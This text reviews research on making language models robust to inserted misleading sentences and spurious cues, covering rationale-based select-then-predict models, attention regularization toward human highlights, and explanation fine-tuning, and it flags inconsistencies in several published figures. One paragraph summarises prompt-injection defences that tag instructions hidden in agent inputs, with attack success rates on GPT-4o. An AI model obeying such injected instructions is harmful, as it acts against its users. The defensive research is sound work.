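The select-then-predict models with attack marks scored higher still in all six comparisons, beating training with one attacked copy by 0.7 to 4.6 points. They also beat training with ten copies in all six, though by only 0.2 and 0.3 points in two of them. On SQuAD, which has no human marks, BERT's F1 under attack rose from 62.8 with clean training to 80.4 with attacked copies and 83.1 with attack marks. RoBERTa's rose from 81.0 to 90.4 and 91.4.

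Once the training set contained attacks, it made little difference on average whether r came from annotators or from the attack program. On MultiRC, human marks were 3.2 points better for BERT and 2.6 points worse for RoBERTa. The FEVER scores were nearly identical. With human marks, RoBERTa's rationalizer still kept 32.1% of the attack tokens on MultiRC, which probably explains its lower score. Human marks produce much shorter selections, which are easier for a person to check, but Zhang and colleagues doubt that this justifies the cost of collecting human marks for robustness.

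### Leaving out the evidence

A rationalizer that learns to keep very little text can leave out the attack but also leave out evidence it needs to answer the question. One MultiRC passage describes a party where "all five friends showed up", and Susan later sends each friend a thank-you card. The question is whether Susan sent five cards, and the attack adds "6 thank-you cards did Helen send." The BERT model trained with attacked copies and human marks left out both the attack and the number of friends, and answered "false". The model trained with attack marks kept everything except the attack and answered correctly.

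This error was common. On MultiRC, the BERT model with human marks kept only 57.6% of the tokens that annotators had marked, while the one with attack marks kept 98.6%. When the evidence was missing, the model with human marks tended to answer "false". Zhang and colleagues add that attack marks work better on long passages with a lot of marked evidence. Their figures for this can't be right as printed, because in one group the average human rationale is longer than the average passage.

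Short selections can also protect a model from distractions in the original passage. Another question is whether the Picts were probably the ancestors of the Gododdin, an early medieval people. The model with attack marks removed the whole inserted sentence but still wrongly answered "true". The one with human marks kept part of the inserted sentence but answered correctly. The researchers suggest that this second model had dropped a sentence about the Picts from the original passage that could have misled it.

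### Separating the marks from the architecture

A select-then-predict model trained on human marks differs from a full-context classifier both in its training on the marks and in its architecture, which adds a rationalizer and has about twice as many parameters. Isolating the effect of the marks requires the same two-part model trained without them. Zhang and colleagues report such a model only for SQuAD, where it scored 62.0 under attack against 62.8 for the full-context model, so splitting the model in two did not help by itself. For MultiRC and FEVER, the nearest substitute is Chen and colleagues' comparison of select-then-predict models with and without human marks, where scores under attack were also about equal.

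The same problem affects the 2.4-point advantage of attack marks. No rationalizer in the experiment was trained on attacked examples without marks, so the gain could come partly from the architecture.

The RoBERTa results are also less certain than the BERT results. A significance test across test examples found clear differences between the best select-then-predict model and the strongest full-context model in three of four cases, but not for RoBERTa on FEVER. The scores listed with that test also don't match the main results. Full-context RoBERTa scores 84.8% on attacked MultiRC passages there, but 82.9% in the main results. If 84.8% is correct, the advantage of attack marks shrinks from 2.2 points to 0.3.

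### Attacks that differ from the training attack

All these models were tested on the same attack they were trained on, which can make them look more robust than they are. Jia and Liang showed this in 2017 by training BiDAF, a reading-comprehension network of the time, on automatically generated AddSent sentences. Its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then changed the attack slightly by moving the added sentence from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and using different fake answers. F1 on this variant was only 39.2, compared with 34.3 without the AddSent training. BiDAF had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject fake answers it had seen before.

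Zhang and colleagues insert the sentence at a random point in MultiRC and FEVER, so a model can't succeed by ignoring the end of the passage, but other regularities remain. On SQuAD, BERT trained with attacked copies scored 93.3 on machine-generated attacks, well above its clean score of 86.0. The researchers suspect that the model uses the fake answer as a clue to the real one. For example, if the inserted sentence contains "Michigan Vikings", the answer is probably a similar name, such as "Dallas Cowboys". With ten copies per example, the model became better at exploiting the generator's patterns and its score on machine-generated attacks rose to 95.9, but its score on attacks that crowdworkers had corrected fell from 80.4 to 78.0.

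Marking the attack text during training reduced this problem. The BERT model trained this way scored 88.3 on the machine-generated attacks and 83.1 on the versions crowdworkers had corrected, so what it learned carried over to the corrected sentences. Its rationalizer still kept 27.8% of the attack tokens on SQuAD, compared with 1.4% on MultiRC and 0.2% on FEVER, where the test attacks came straight from the program. However, the crowdworkers had only polished AddSent sentences, which is a much milder change than a new kind of attack, and Zhang and colleagues limit their claims to AddSent.

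An attacker who knew about the defence could look for misleading text that the rationalizer would keep. A rationalizer trained with attack marks keeps over 95% of the text outside the attack, so an unfamiliar misleading sentence would probably reach the predictor intact. One trained with human marks drops most of the passage, but a sentence that looks enough like evidence would still get through. These experiments don't directly test either possibility. Some transfer to unfamiliar attacks seems possible, because Chen and colleagues' ART trained models to reject random Wikipedia sentences and also protected them against sentences modelled on the claim.

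Training a model to resist one kind of attack need not make it any more robust to a very different kind. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) trained BERT to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to the numbers that represent its input. This improved accuracy on ordinary questions and so raised the scores under AddSent, but it barely narrowed the gap between ordinary and AddSent scores. A model that draws on WordNet, the word database from which AddSent takes its antonyms, had the smallest gap.

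Recent defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read, also mark and delete inserted text. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025), in *CommandSans*, trained a 279-million-parameter tagger to find every instruction addressed to an AI system, whether malicious or not. GPT-4 supplied the training labels, so they are not human rationales. In tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 34.7% of the time without a defence. A tagger trained to recognize only malicious injections lowered this to 21.9%, while the tagger for all instructions lowered it to 5.8%. The two taggers learned from different texts as well as different labels, so the labels may not account for the whole gap. Adding known attacks to the all-instructions tagger's training data gave the best result, 3.5%.

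A broad rule about what doesn't belong in the text may therefore generalize better than a collection of known attacks. That rule works for prompt injection because documents seldom need to give an AI system orders. But a sentence like "DYNAMO Leverkusen Cologne was founded in 1998" gives no orders and could appear in an encyclopedia. *PARSE* (2026), which deals with injected text written in the style of professional documents, describes tagging instructions as untested against attacks without instruction-like wording.

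### Other ways to combine rationales with altered text

Human marks can also tell a program which words it must leave alone. Li, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction*, generated altered film reviews by changing names, places and numbers outside the marked phrases, so that the reasons for the label stayed intact. Such changes can matter. In one positive review, turning "George Sanders" into "Halo Sanders" and altering a few other names and numbers made a BERT classifier answer "negative". Their model, AT-BMC, trains on the altered reviews and learns to predict both the label and the human marks. It also trains on the worst small shift δ in the input's numerical representation x:

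max L(f(x + δ), y), for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss on the correct label y, and ε limits the size of the shift.

Li and colleagues tested AT-BMC and an ordinary BERT classifier on 100 reviews with three attacks that replace or misspell words. BERT got 1, 9 and 3 reviews right under these attacks, and AT-BMC got 22, 38 and 38. They also report that the third attack's success rate fell from 97% to 27%, but this overstates the improvement. With a 27% success rate and 38 reviews right after the attack, AT-BMC would have had only 52 right before it. Its reported clean accuracy is 94%, which would make the success rate about 60%.

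It is also unclear how much the human marks contributed. Li and colleagues tested versions of the method with one part removed at a time, but they report only clean accuracy and agreement with annotators for these. An earlier model that learned from human marks without adversarial training got 9, 31 and 4 reviews right under the same attacks. It did better than ordinary BERT, clearly so under the second attack, but the two models differ in more than their use of the marks. None of the three attacks inserts a sentence, so the results are weak evidence about robustness to AddSent.

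One can also change the decisive words, rather than mark them, and show the model that the answer changes. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) introduces VitaminC, a dataset built from Wikipedia revisions that alter a fact. One revision changes the figure for total Toyota Prius sales from 4.7 to 5.264 million, so a claim of more than 5 million is false under the old sentence and true under the new one. A model that only checks whether the evidence resembles the claim will get one of the two versions wrong. Annotators wrote claims for such pairs of sentences and edited FEVER evidence to create more, producing over 400,000 pairs of claims and evidence.

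The researchers trained ALBERT-xlarge, a relative of BERT, on FEVER with and without VitaminC. When the evidence changed in a way that should change the answer, the model changed its answer 65% of the time without VitaminC and 91% with it. Accuracy on adversarial claims, which other research teams had written to defeat FEVER models, rose from 72.6% to 80.9%, while accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims fell from 96.5% to 96.1%. The content of the extra data helped, not just its quantity. With the training set fixed at 100,000 examples, replacing more FEVER examples with VitaminC ones kept improving results on the adversarial claims.

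Schuster and colleagues also used the edited words as automatic rationales. Training a separate model on them raised its F1 at identifying the words people consider decisive from 37.3 to 47.4. But the fact-checking classifier doesn't use that model, so the classifier's robustness came from the contrasting pairs. The classifier also receives a single preselected evidence sentence. VitaminC trains it to distinguish "1998" from "2000", or one club from another, but in the experiments it never has to pick the right sentence out of a passage that contains an attack.

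## Does steering attention toward human highlights reduce reliance on spurious cues?

Training a classifier to attend to the words that annotators marked often makes it more accurate on unfamiliar data, but training it to attend to randomly chosen words often works about as well. Human highlights had a clearer advantage when researchers added a strong spurious cue to the training data. *BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) altered the punctuation in a quarter of 500 film reviews so that it revealed the label, and tested BERT on reviews whose punctuation pointed to the wrong label. BERT's F1 was 0.07 after ordinary training, 0.09 after training with random words and 0.27 after training with human highlights. (F1 here combines precision and recall for each label, then averages across labels. A perfect score is 1.) A model that ignored the punctuation would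 have scored about 0.9, so even the model trained with human highlights followed the cue most of the time.

### From highlights to a loss

Attention regularization needs the highlights only during training. In BERT, the loss usually acts on the attention of the classification token, a marker that BERT adds to the start of every text. The output layer predicts the label from this token's final vector. Each layer of BERT-base has 12 attention heads, and each head computes its own weights for how much information the classification token takes from every other token.

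Suppose a review reads "A dull and lifeless film", its label is "negative", and an annotator marked "dull" and "lifeless".

1. Extract the attention. The last layer gives each word a weight, and the weights sum to 1 (ignoring special tokens for simplicity). Herrewijnen and colleagues average them over all heads.
2. Turn the marks into a target. Each mark is 0 or 1, and dividing by the number of marked words makes them sum to 1 as well.
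3. Measure the mismatch, for instance by adding up the squared differences.
4. Multiply the mismatch by a weight λ and add it to the label loss.

| | A | dull | and | lifeless | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Target d | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model's attention a | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Squared difference | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.0625 | 0.16 | 0.0225 |

The total loss is

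L = L(label) + λ · Σᵢ (aᵢ − dᵢ)²

The squared differences add up to a mismatch of 0.425. If the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.7, the label loss is 0.36, and with λ = 1 the total loss is 0.78. Moving 0.1 of the attention from "and" to "lifeless" would lower the mismatch to 0.315. Training favours this change unless it raises the label loss by more than 0.11.

Researchers vary each of these steps. Herrewijnen and colleagues apply a softmax to the marks, which gives unmarked words a share of the target too. In the example, each unmarked word gets 0.12 and each marked word gets 0.32. Using a softmax instead of dividing by the number of marked words makes a large difference in long texts. Their film reviews average 489 tokens, of which 33 are marked. A softmax over such a review assigns only about 16% of the attention to the marked tokens, while dividing would assign them 100%.

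The mismatch can also be tiny. For an untrained BERT, the mean squared difference on these reviews is about 0.0000008, so the researchers rescale the two losses to start equal before applying λ. Other measures include the mean absolute difference and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. An order loss requires only that every marked word get more attention than any unmarked one.

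Some losses use gradient attributions instead of attention weights in step 1. The usual choice is Input×Gradient, which multiplies each word's input vector by the gradient of the output with respect to that vector. The result estimates how much the word contributes to the output and depends on every layer of the network, while last-layer attention covers a single step near the end. These scores don't add up to a fixed total, so *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) compares them with the raw marks (0, 1, 0, 1, 0 in the example) instead of a distribution.

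### Early gains on unfamiliar data

In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) trained BERT on 550,152 pairs from e-SNLI. They steered its attention toward the average of two targets, one based on the highlighted words and the other on words that appear in both the written explanation and the sentence pair. For the second target, the explanation "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims" marks "dog", "sleeping" and "swims". They supervised only three of the last layer's 12 attention heads, the ones that had helped most when supervised individually.

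Across 25 runs, average accuracy on SNLI rose from 89.8% to 90.2%. On MNLI, an NLI set with text from other sources, it rose by 0.8 to 0.9 points. HANS accuracy rose from 56.8% to 58.4%, but this gain was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Accuracy did not improve on ANLI, a set that people wrote to fool models. Both versions scored about 32% on it, roughly chance for three labels.

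The most direct test of spurious cues was SNLI-hard, which contains the test pairs that a model reading only the hypothesis gets wrong. Accuracy on SNLI-hard rose from 79.4% to 80.2%. The gain is statistically significant but small, and the gap between SNLI and SNLI-hard shrank only from 10.4 points to 10.0. Attention changed much more. When Stacey and colleagues supervised all 12 heads, the premise's share of attention rose from 23% to 51% in the last layer and from 31% to 54% in the layer below, which they didn't supervise. A model that uses the premise more should depend less on cues in the hypothesis, but the small gain on SNLI-hard suggests that most of this dependence remained.

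Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, compared 18 versions of the loss, combining three ways of scoring words (last-layer attention, Input×Gradient and a separately trained scorer) with six measures of mismatch. They trained BigBird, a relative of BERT that accepts longer texts, on either e-SNLI or SST, a set of short film reviews. No version significantly improved scores on new examples from the same source as the training data, but many improved scores on examples from other sources. With attention and the mean absolute difference, accuracy rose from 90.7% to 92.2% on Amazon reviews, from 92.1% to 94.8% on Yelp reviews and from 89.8% to 96.2% on long film reviews. In NLI, Input×Gradient generally worked better than attention, and its best version raised F1 on MNLI from 46.2 to 55.3. The separately trained scorer often made results worse.

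They also used contrast sets, test examples with small edits that change their meaning. A model counts as consistent on an example only if it answers the original and all its edited versions correctly, which is hard to do using a superficial cue. The same attention loss raised consistency from 73.9% to 81.3% on film reviews, but only from 16.8% to 18.0% on NLI.

Each of these scores is an average of only three runs, and the ordinary model's accuracy on long film reviews varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Ferreira and colleagues later ran the same kind of model with the same loss 15 times. Their gain on long film reviews was 2.1 points of F1, compared with 6.3 points of accuracy in the earlier experiment, and their gain on Yelp was 0.7 points, compared with 2.7. Much of the average improvement came from fewer runs going badly.

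Joshi and colleagues also tried replacing the highlights with general lists of sentiment words, marking every occurrence of a listed word. With Input×Gradient, models trained with the lists scored 95.8% on long film reviews, compared with 95.5% for the highlights. Some of the benefit therefore requires only knowing which words usually express sentiment, without anyone explaining individual labels. But on template-based tests of specific skills, most models trained with the lists failed more often than the ordinary model.

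Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, tested two methods that use highlights without an attention loss. One trains a shared encoder to predict both the label and the highlighted words, and the other is a select-then-predict model. They trained BERT and ELECTRA on 1,200 film reviews or 6,318 NLI pairs. The table gives accuracy for reviews and F1 for NLI, averaged over five runs.

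| Test data | BERT: labels only | BERT: shared encoder | BERT: select-then-predict | ELECTRA: labels only | ELECTRA: shared encoder | ELECTRA: select-then-predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, same source | 85.9 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 93.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| Edited film reviews | 89.3 | 91.6 | 87.5 | 91.6 | 93.7 | 91.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 78.1 | 83.5 | 92.3 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 84.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 86.8 | 85.7 | 91.6 | 79.0 | 84.6 | 94.7 |
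| NLI, same source | 88.7 | 89.8 | 77.7 | 96.0 | 95.0 | 85.4 |
| MNLI | 69.7 | 68.1 | 69.8 | 86.5 | 81.9 | 77.1 |

Highlights helped considerably on Amazon and Yelp reviews but brought no overall gain in NLI. Katakkar and colleagues suggest that vocabulary explains the difference. Annotators marked about 21% of the distinct words in the film reviews at least once, but about 80% of those in the NLI pairs. "Amazing" usually signals a positive review, while hardly any word signals entailment in general, so a model learns little from NLI highlights that it can reuse. Stacey and colleagues did find gains in NLI, but they used a different method and 87 times as many training pairs, so the two results don't contradict each other.

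Of the tests here, the edited film reviews come closest to measuring reliance on spurious cues, because people changed just enough of each review to reverse its sentiment. The select-then-predict models improved most on Amazon and Yelp reviews but didn't improve on the edited film reviews. Better accuracy on unfamiliar reviews evidently doesn't have to come from less reliance on spurious cues.

### Do the models rely more on the marked words?

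A low attention loss shows that attention has moved to the marked words, but the predicted label may still depend on other words. By the last layer, the vector at each word's position contains information from the rest of the text, so the classification token can attend to the position of "dull" and still pick up information about an exclamation mark at the end of the sentence.

Ferreira and colleagues tested for this by measuring each word's influence with methods not used in training. One of these, DecompX, traces each word's contribution through all the layers. They trained BigBird on SST and scored agreement with the highlights as the percent chance that a random highlighted word ranks above a random unhighlighted one in influence. They also tried a loss on attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers.

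Ordinary joint training lets the model trade the two losses against each other. The researchers therefore also trained constrained versions, which minimise

L(label), subject to L(highlights) ≤ b

They set b close to the lowest value the model reached when trained on the highlights alone. The first two results columns show agreement with the highlights on SST, and the last three show F1.

| Training | Attention agreement | DecompX agreement | SST | Long film reviews | Yelp |
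|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 |
| Last-layer attention, joint | 78.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| Rollout, joint | 37.0 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 |
| Last-layer attention, constrained | 87.6 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 |
| Rollout, constrained | 63.2 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 |
| Input×Gradient, constrained | 63.9 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 |

Joint training with the attention loss more than doubled agreement with the human highlights in the last layer but barely changed agreement measured with DecompX. Agreement measured with rollout and Input×Gradient didn't rise either, though it rose from 59.0 to 64.5 when measured with ALTI. The model still did better on unfamiliar reviews, so greater reliance on the highlighted words probably doesn't explain the gain.

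Joint training on rollout or Input×Gradient hardly improved agreement with the human highlights, even on the measure it targeted. Both measures depend on the whole network, so training can't lower the loss by changing only the last layer. When Ferreira and colleagues forced the rollout loss down, the model relied more on the highlighted words by all six measures they used, but its F1 fell by about 1.5 to 3 points on every test set. The Input×Gradient version did much worse on long film reviews, where its scores also varied greatly between runs.

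This doesn't show that relying on good reasons is harmful. The rollout target gives every marked word an equal share of attention and unmarked words none, which only crudely describes how people read a review. The marks are also indirect, because a rule derived them from people's sentiment ratings of individual phrases in SST. None of the test sets contains a known spurious cue, so a model could have lost accuracy for other reasons while relying less on such cues.

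### Replacing the highlights with random words

To test whether it matters which tokens are marked, Herrewijnen and colleagues randomly selected as many tokens in each training text as humans had marked, using unmarked tokens where possible. They trained BERT and DeBERTa, a later variant of BERT, to classify film reviews, hate speech and opinions on political topics. The training sets ranged from 100 examples to the full datasets, the largest of which had 14,102. Each score is the average of three runs.

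On ordinary tests, the random words often did as well as the highlights. With 500 film reviews and the KL divergence as the measure of mismatch, BERT's F1 on new reviews from the same source rose from 0.74 to 0.92 with either human highlights or random words. On Yelp, it rose from 0.53 to 0.80 with human highlights and 0.78 with random words. The gaps were larger with other measures of mismatch. On film reviews, human highlights scored higher with squared differences (0.92 against 0.80), but random words scored higher with absolute differences (0.92 against 0.81).

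The gains mostly disappeared with more data. When BERT trained on all 1,472 film reviews, its F1 on Yelp was 0.79 without an attention loss and 0.80 with the KL loss and either target. The large gains at 500 reviews may partly reflect bad luck in the runs without an attention loss, whose film-review scores had a standard deviation of 0.16.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suspected that the attention loss makes it harder for the model to memorise its training examples by adding noise to training. To test this, they shuffled the labels, so the model could learn them only by memorising individual examples. BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps without an attention loss but not with one, and the curves for human and random attention targets looked much alike. On ordinary tests, a loss that spreads attention evenly over the text performed about the same as no attention loss, so not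 every kind of attention loss helps.

Their results also support Ferreira and colleagues' finding about reliance. They used SHAP, which estimates a word's influence by hiding parts of the text and measuring how the output changes. After training on all of SST with the KL loss and human highlights, BERT's attention agreed with the highlights far more than before (0.83 against 0.49, where 0.5 is chance). But SHAP's agreement with the highlights was 0.61, slightly below the ordinary model's 0.64.

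### A planted cue in the punctuation

Herrewijnen and colleagues then ran a more direct test of spurious cues. They took 500 film reviews and altered 25%, 50% or 75% of them. They replaced every full stop and question mark with an exclamation mark in the altered positive reviews, and every full stop and exclamation mark with a question mark in the altered negative ones. They tested the models on three versions of the test reviews: with the same cue, with the cue flipped to point to the wrong label, and with the original punctuation.

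In every setting, BERT scored at least 0.99 on reviews with the cue. The table gives F1 on flipped reviews, then on unmodified ones, for each share of altered training reviews.

| Loss and target | BERT, 25% | BERT, 50% | BERT, 75% | DeBERTa, 25% | DeBERTa, 50% | DeBERTa, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention loss | 0.07 / 0.89 | 0.00 / 0.83 | 0.00 / 0.55 | 0.51 / 0.89 | 0.16 / 0.90 | 0.05 / 0.88 |
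| Even spread | 0.05 / 0.78 | 0.00 / 0.78 | 0.00 / 0.57 | 0.51 / 0.89 | 0.16 / 0.90 | 0.05 / 0.88 |
| Total attention on unmarked words, human | 0.23 / 0.88 | 0.00 / 0.79 | 0.00 / 0.64 | 0.47 / 0.94 | 0.34 / 0.94 | 0.08 / 0.93 |
| Total attention on unmarked words, random | 0.11 / 0.91 | 0.00 / 0.71 | 0.00 / 0.59 | 0.43 / 0.94 | 0.31 / 0.93 | 0.08 / 0.93 |
| KL divergence, human | 0.11 / 0.91 | 0.06 / 0.88 | 0.00 / 0.82 | 0.65 / 0.94 | 0.17 / 0.93 | 0.06 / 0.93 |
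| KL divergence, random | 0.08 / 0.89 | 0.00 / 0.73 | 0.00 / 0.62 | 0.56 / 0.94 | 0.13 / 0.94 | 0.06 / 0.93 |
| Absolute difference, human | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.05 / 0.87 | 0.00 / 0.78 | 0.73 / 0.89 | 0.30 / 0.95 | 0.37 / 0.94 |
| Absolute difference, random | 0.08 / 0.90 | 0.00 / 0.86 | 0.00 / 0.43 | 0.52 / 0.94 | 0.21 / 0.94 | 0.20 / 0.93 |
| Squared difference, human | 0.27 / 0.90 | 0.07 / 0.86 | 0.01 / 0.83 | 0.55 / 0.94 | 0.17 / 0.85 | 0.06 / 0.86 |
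| Squared difference, random | 0.09 / 0.86 | 0.00 / 0.80 | 0.00 / 0.57 | 0.55 / 0.94 | 0.17 / 0.85 | 0.06 / 0.86 |
| Order loss, human | 0.07 / 0.87 | 0.01 / 0.75 | 0.00 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.94 | 0.45 / 0.92 | 0.45 / 0.69 |
| Order loss, random | 0.07 / 0.84 | 0.02 / 0.85 | 0.00 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.93 | 0.45 / 0.90 | 0.31 / 0.73 |

With a quarter of the training reviews altered, BERT scored higher on flipped reviews when steered toward human highlights than toward random words for four of the five measures, and the two tied for the fifth. The random words never included exclamation or question marks, so neither kind of target directed attention to the cue. The highlights' advantage must therefore come from directing attention to words that carry the sentiment.

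With three quarters of the reviews altered, BERT failed almost completely on flipped reviews, whichever loss was used. With the squared-difference loss, human highlights still raised its F1 on unmodified reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, while random words raised it only to 0.57. BERT probably learned from the highlights to use a review's words when the punctuation was uninformative, but still relied more on the punctuation when the two conflicted. Changing the punctuation could therefore still reverse such a model's answers, despite its much better performance on ordinary reviews.

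DeBERTa relied less on the cue to begin with. Its best results with human highlights came from the absolute difference, with which human highlights beat random words on flipped reviews at all three levels. At 25%, however, the standard deviation for random words was 0.34, larger than the 0.21 gap between the two targets. The order loss gave high scores on flipped reviews with both targets, but at 75% its scores on cued reviews fell to 0.85 and 0.77. At least one run had probably failed to train. Such a run can raise the average on flipped reviews, because a model that gives every review the same label still scores about 0.33 on them.

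The published DeBERTa results also probably contain errors. The two rows for squared differences are identical, even though the models trained on different words, and the rows for no attention loss and even spread are identical too. For both BERT and DeBERTa, the standard deviations listed for human highlights are the same at all three cue levels, so it isn't clear how much those runs varied.

In the experiment with 50% altered reviews, F1 on flipped reviews rose as Herrewijnen and colleagues increased λ, the weight given to human highlights. But a developer who doesn't know about a cue has no flipped reviews to use for choosing λ. If the validation reviews contain the same cue, BERT already scores 1.00 on them, so the developer sees no reason to raise λ. Ferreira and colleagues encountered a related problem on natural data, where neither accuracy on familiar reviews nor agreement with the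 highlights predicted which models would do best on unfamiliar ones.

Human highlights don't identify the spurious cue, unlike the masks in Ross and colleagues' 2017 experiment with digits. A loss on last-layer attention also doesn't prevent earlier layers from using that cue.

### How much comes from the human marks?

Herrewijnen and colleagues describe their random-word control as new, but Stacey and colleagues ran a similar one in 2021, shuffling the target weights among the words of the premise and, separately, among those of the hypothesis. BERT then scored 89.5% on SNLI and 78.8% on SNLI-hard, slightly worse than without the attention loss (89.8% and 79.4%). The gains from real highlights in that experiment therefore can't have come from noise.

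The two results are compatible if noise mainly helps when data is scarce. A model can easily memorise 500 training reviews, so anything that hinders memorisation may help. Memorisation is less of a problem with 550,152 training pairs, and a meaningless target mostly interferes with learning. The targets also differ in strictness, since Stacey and colleagues' target assigns all the attention to the chosen words and the softmax target doesn't. No experiment has varied the amount of data and the strictness of the target separately.

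How much human highlights improve on random words also depends on the test. For BERT trained on 500 film reviews with the KL loss, steering attention toward random words produces a gain of 0.25 on Yelp, compared with 0.27 for human highlights. On flipped punctuation, with a quarter of the reviews altered and a squared-difference loss, the gains are 0.02 for random words and 0.20 for human highlights. On unmodified reviews, after training with 75% altered, they are 0.02 and 0.28. Added noise therefore explains most of the improvement on ordinary tests when training data is scarce, while the choice of words explains most of BERT's reduced reliance on the planted cue. The second conclusion is less certain because it rests on one artificial cue and three runs per setting.

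## Does learning to write explanations reduce reliance on spurious cues?

Two experiments had nearly opposite results. Ross and colleagues (2022) trained six small models to write an explanation after each label. This often reduced the models' reliance on spurious cues when there was little training data, but often increased it when there was more. Ludan, Meng and colleagues (*Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, 2023) trained GPT-3 on data with strong planted cues and found a large benefit. On natural language inference, GPT-3's accuracy averaged 71.4% when it learned from labels alone and 84.4% when it also learned to write explanations.

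### Six small models and their training data

Ross and colleagues trained six pretrained text-generating models with between 140 and 774 million parameters: the base and large versions of T5 and BART, and the medium and large versions of GPT-2. They used training sets of 1,000 to 100,000 NLI pairs with explanations from e-SNLI, or 1,000 to 7,598 multiple-choice commonsense questions with explanations from ECQA.

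The ordinary model learns to output "contradiction" when the premise describes a couple playing in the tide with their son and the hypothesis is "The family is sitting down for dinner". The self-rationalizing model learns to add that the family can't do both at once. Its training set contains every example twice, once with the label alone and once with the label and the explanation. In early trials this worked better than training only on outputs with explanations, perhaps because that fits the model too much to writing explanations.

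The standard T5 models had already been trained on all of SNLI, which would have invalidated any comparison of training set sizes, so the researchers used versions that had received further general language training. They trained over 700 models and averaged results over five runs per setting for NLI and ten for the commonsense questions.

### HANS, CAD and the hard subsets

Ross and colleagues measured reliance on cues in three main ways. One used HANS, which contains pairs built from templates in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhou and Tan, 2021) gives a template-based example with the premise "if the psychologists ran, the programmers existed" and the hypothesis "the psychologists ran". The premise doesn't establish that anyone ran, but a model that has learned to associate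 shared words with entailment will answer "entailment". HANS has only two labels, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) pairs each original example with a version that a person edited to change its correct label. A model that relies on a word the editor left unchanged will tend to give both versions the same label.

The hard subsets come from the ordinary test sets, so they test for cues without introducing unfamiliar kinds of text. To build them, Ross and colleagues first looked for words that go with a particular label in the training data more often than chance would explain. The usual measure is a z-statistic:

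z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

n is the number of training examples that contain the word, p̂ is the share of them with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word were unrelated to the label. Suppose a word appears in 900 NLI pairs and half of them are contradictions. With three equally common labels, p₀ is one third and z is 10.6. If the word appears in only 18 pairs and half are contradictions, z is 1.5, which could easily be chance.

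Ross and colleagues counted every feature with a z above 2 as a cue. In SNLI they found 3,496 cues, including "sleeping" (80.7) and "nobody" (68.4) for contradiction. Word overlap had the highest z (140.2), because pairs are entailments unusually often when the premise contains at least 80% of the hypothesis's words. For the commonsense questions they found only 43 cues. The strongest was "fountain" (3.5), which appears in correct answers more often than expected.

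A test example is hard if its cues point to a wrong answer and easy if they point to the right one. The researchers excluded examples with cues of both kinds, which left 333 hard and 76 easy NLI pairs, and 372 hard and 82 easy commonsense questions.

A high z-statistic shows that a word's link to a label is unlikely to be due to chance, but the link may still be weak. A word found in 100,000 NLI pairs would count as a cue if 33.7% of those pairs had the same label, although using it would hardly help a model. About one unrelated word in 44 would also pass the threshold, so some of the 43 commonsense cues are probably due to chance.

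### Gains with little data, losses with more

On NLI, learning to write explanations made the BART and GPT-2 models less reliant on spurious cues when the training set was small. With larger training sets, it tended to lower accuracy on both the hard subset and SNLI-hard, and to widen the accuracy gap between easy and hard pairs. BART-large did not show these losses.

T5 didn't fit the pattern. Training with explanations lowered both T5 models' accuracy on HANS at every training-set size, but with 5,000 or more examples it narrowed T5-large's accuracy gap between easy and hard pairs. Ross and colleagues suggest that T5's different pretraining might be responsible, but they don't claim to know how.

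Within each family, the larger model usually gained more or lost less than the smaller one. On the commonsense questions, explanations generally helped BART-large and GPT-2 large, while the other four models tended to do worse with the full 7,598 questions. Most gains on the hard commonsense questions were no larger than their standard errors, so the evidence for a benefit there is weak even with little data.

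The effect of explanations on one robustness test was also a poor guide to their effect on another. Across all the NLI settings, their effects on HANS and CAD had a correlation of only 0.27. Changes in ordinary test accuracy didn't reliably predict changes in some of the robustness measures either, with correlations as low as 0.50.

### Shuffled explanations

Having to write any text at all might discourage a model from memorising its training examples. To test this, Ross and colleagues shuffled the explanations so they no longer matched their inputs. The table shows accuracy on the hard NLI subset after training on 1,000 examples, with standard errors over five runs.

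| Model | Labels only | Change with true explanations | Change with shuffled ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 56.86 | +1.41 ± 0.46 | −4.40 ± 1.52 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47.59 | +3.61 ± 2.16 | 0.00 ± 3.09 |
| BART-large | 73.82 | +2.04 ± 0.91 | −2.51 ± 1.60 |
| T5-large | 75.45 | −0.42 ± 1.11 | −2.62 ± 1.25 |

All four models did better with true explanations than with shuffled ones, by 2.2 to 5.8 points, so the content of the explanations seems to matter. By contrast, on ordinary tests, steering attention toward random words often helped about as much as using human highlights.

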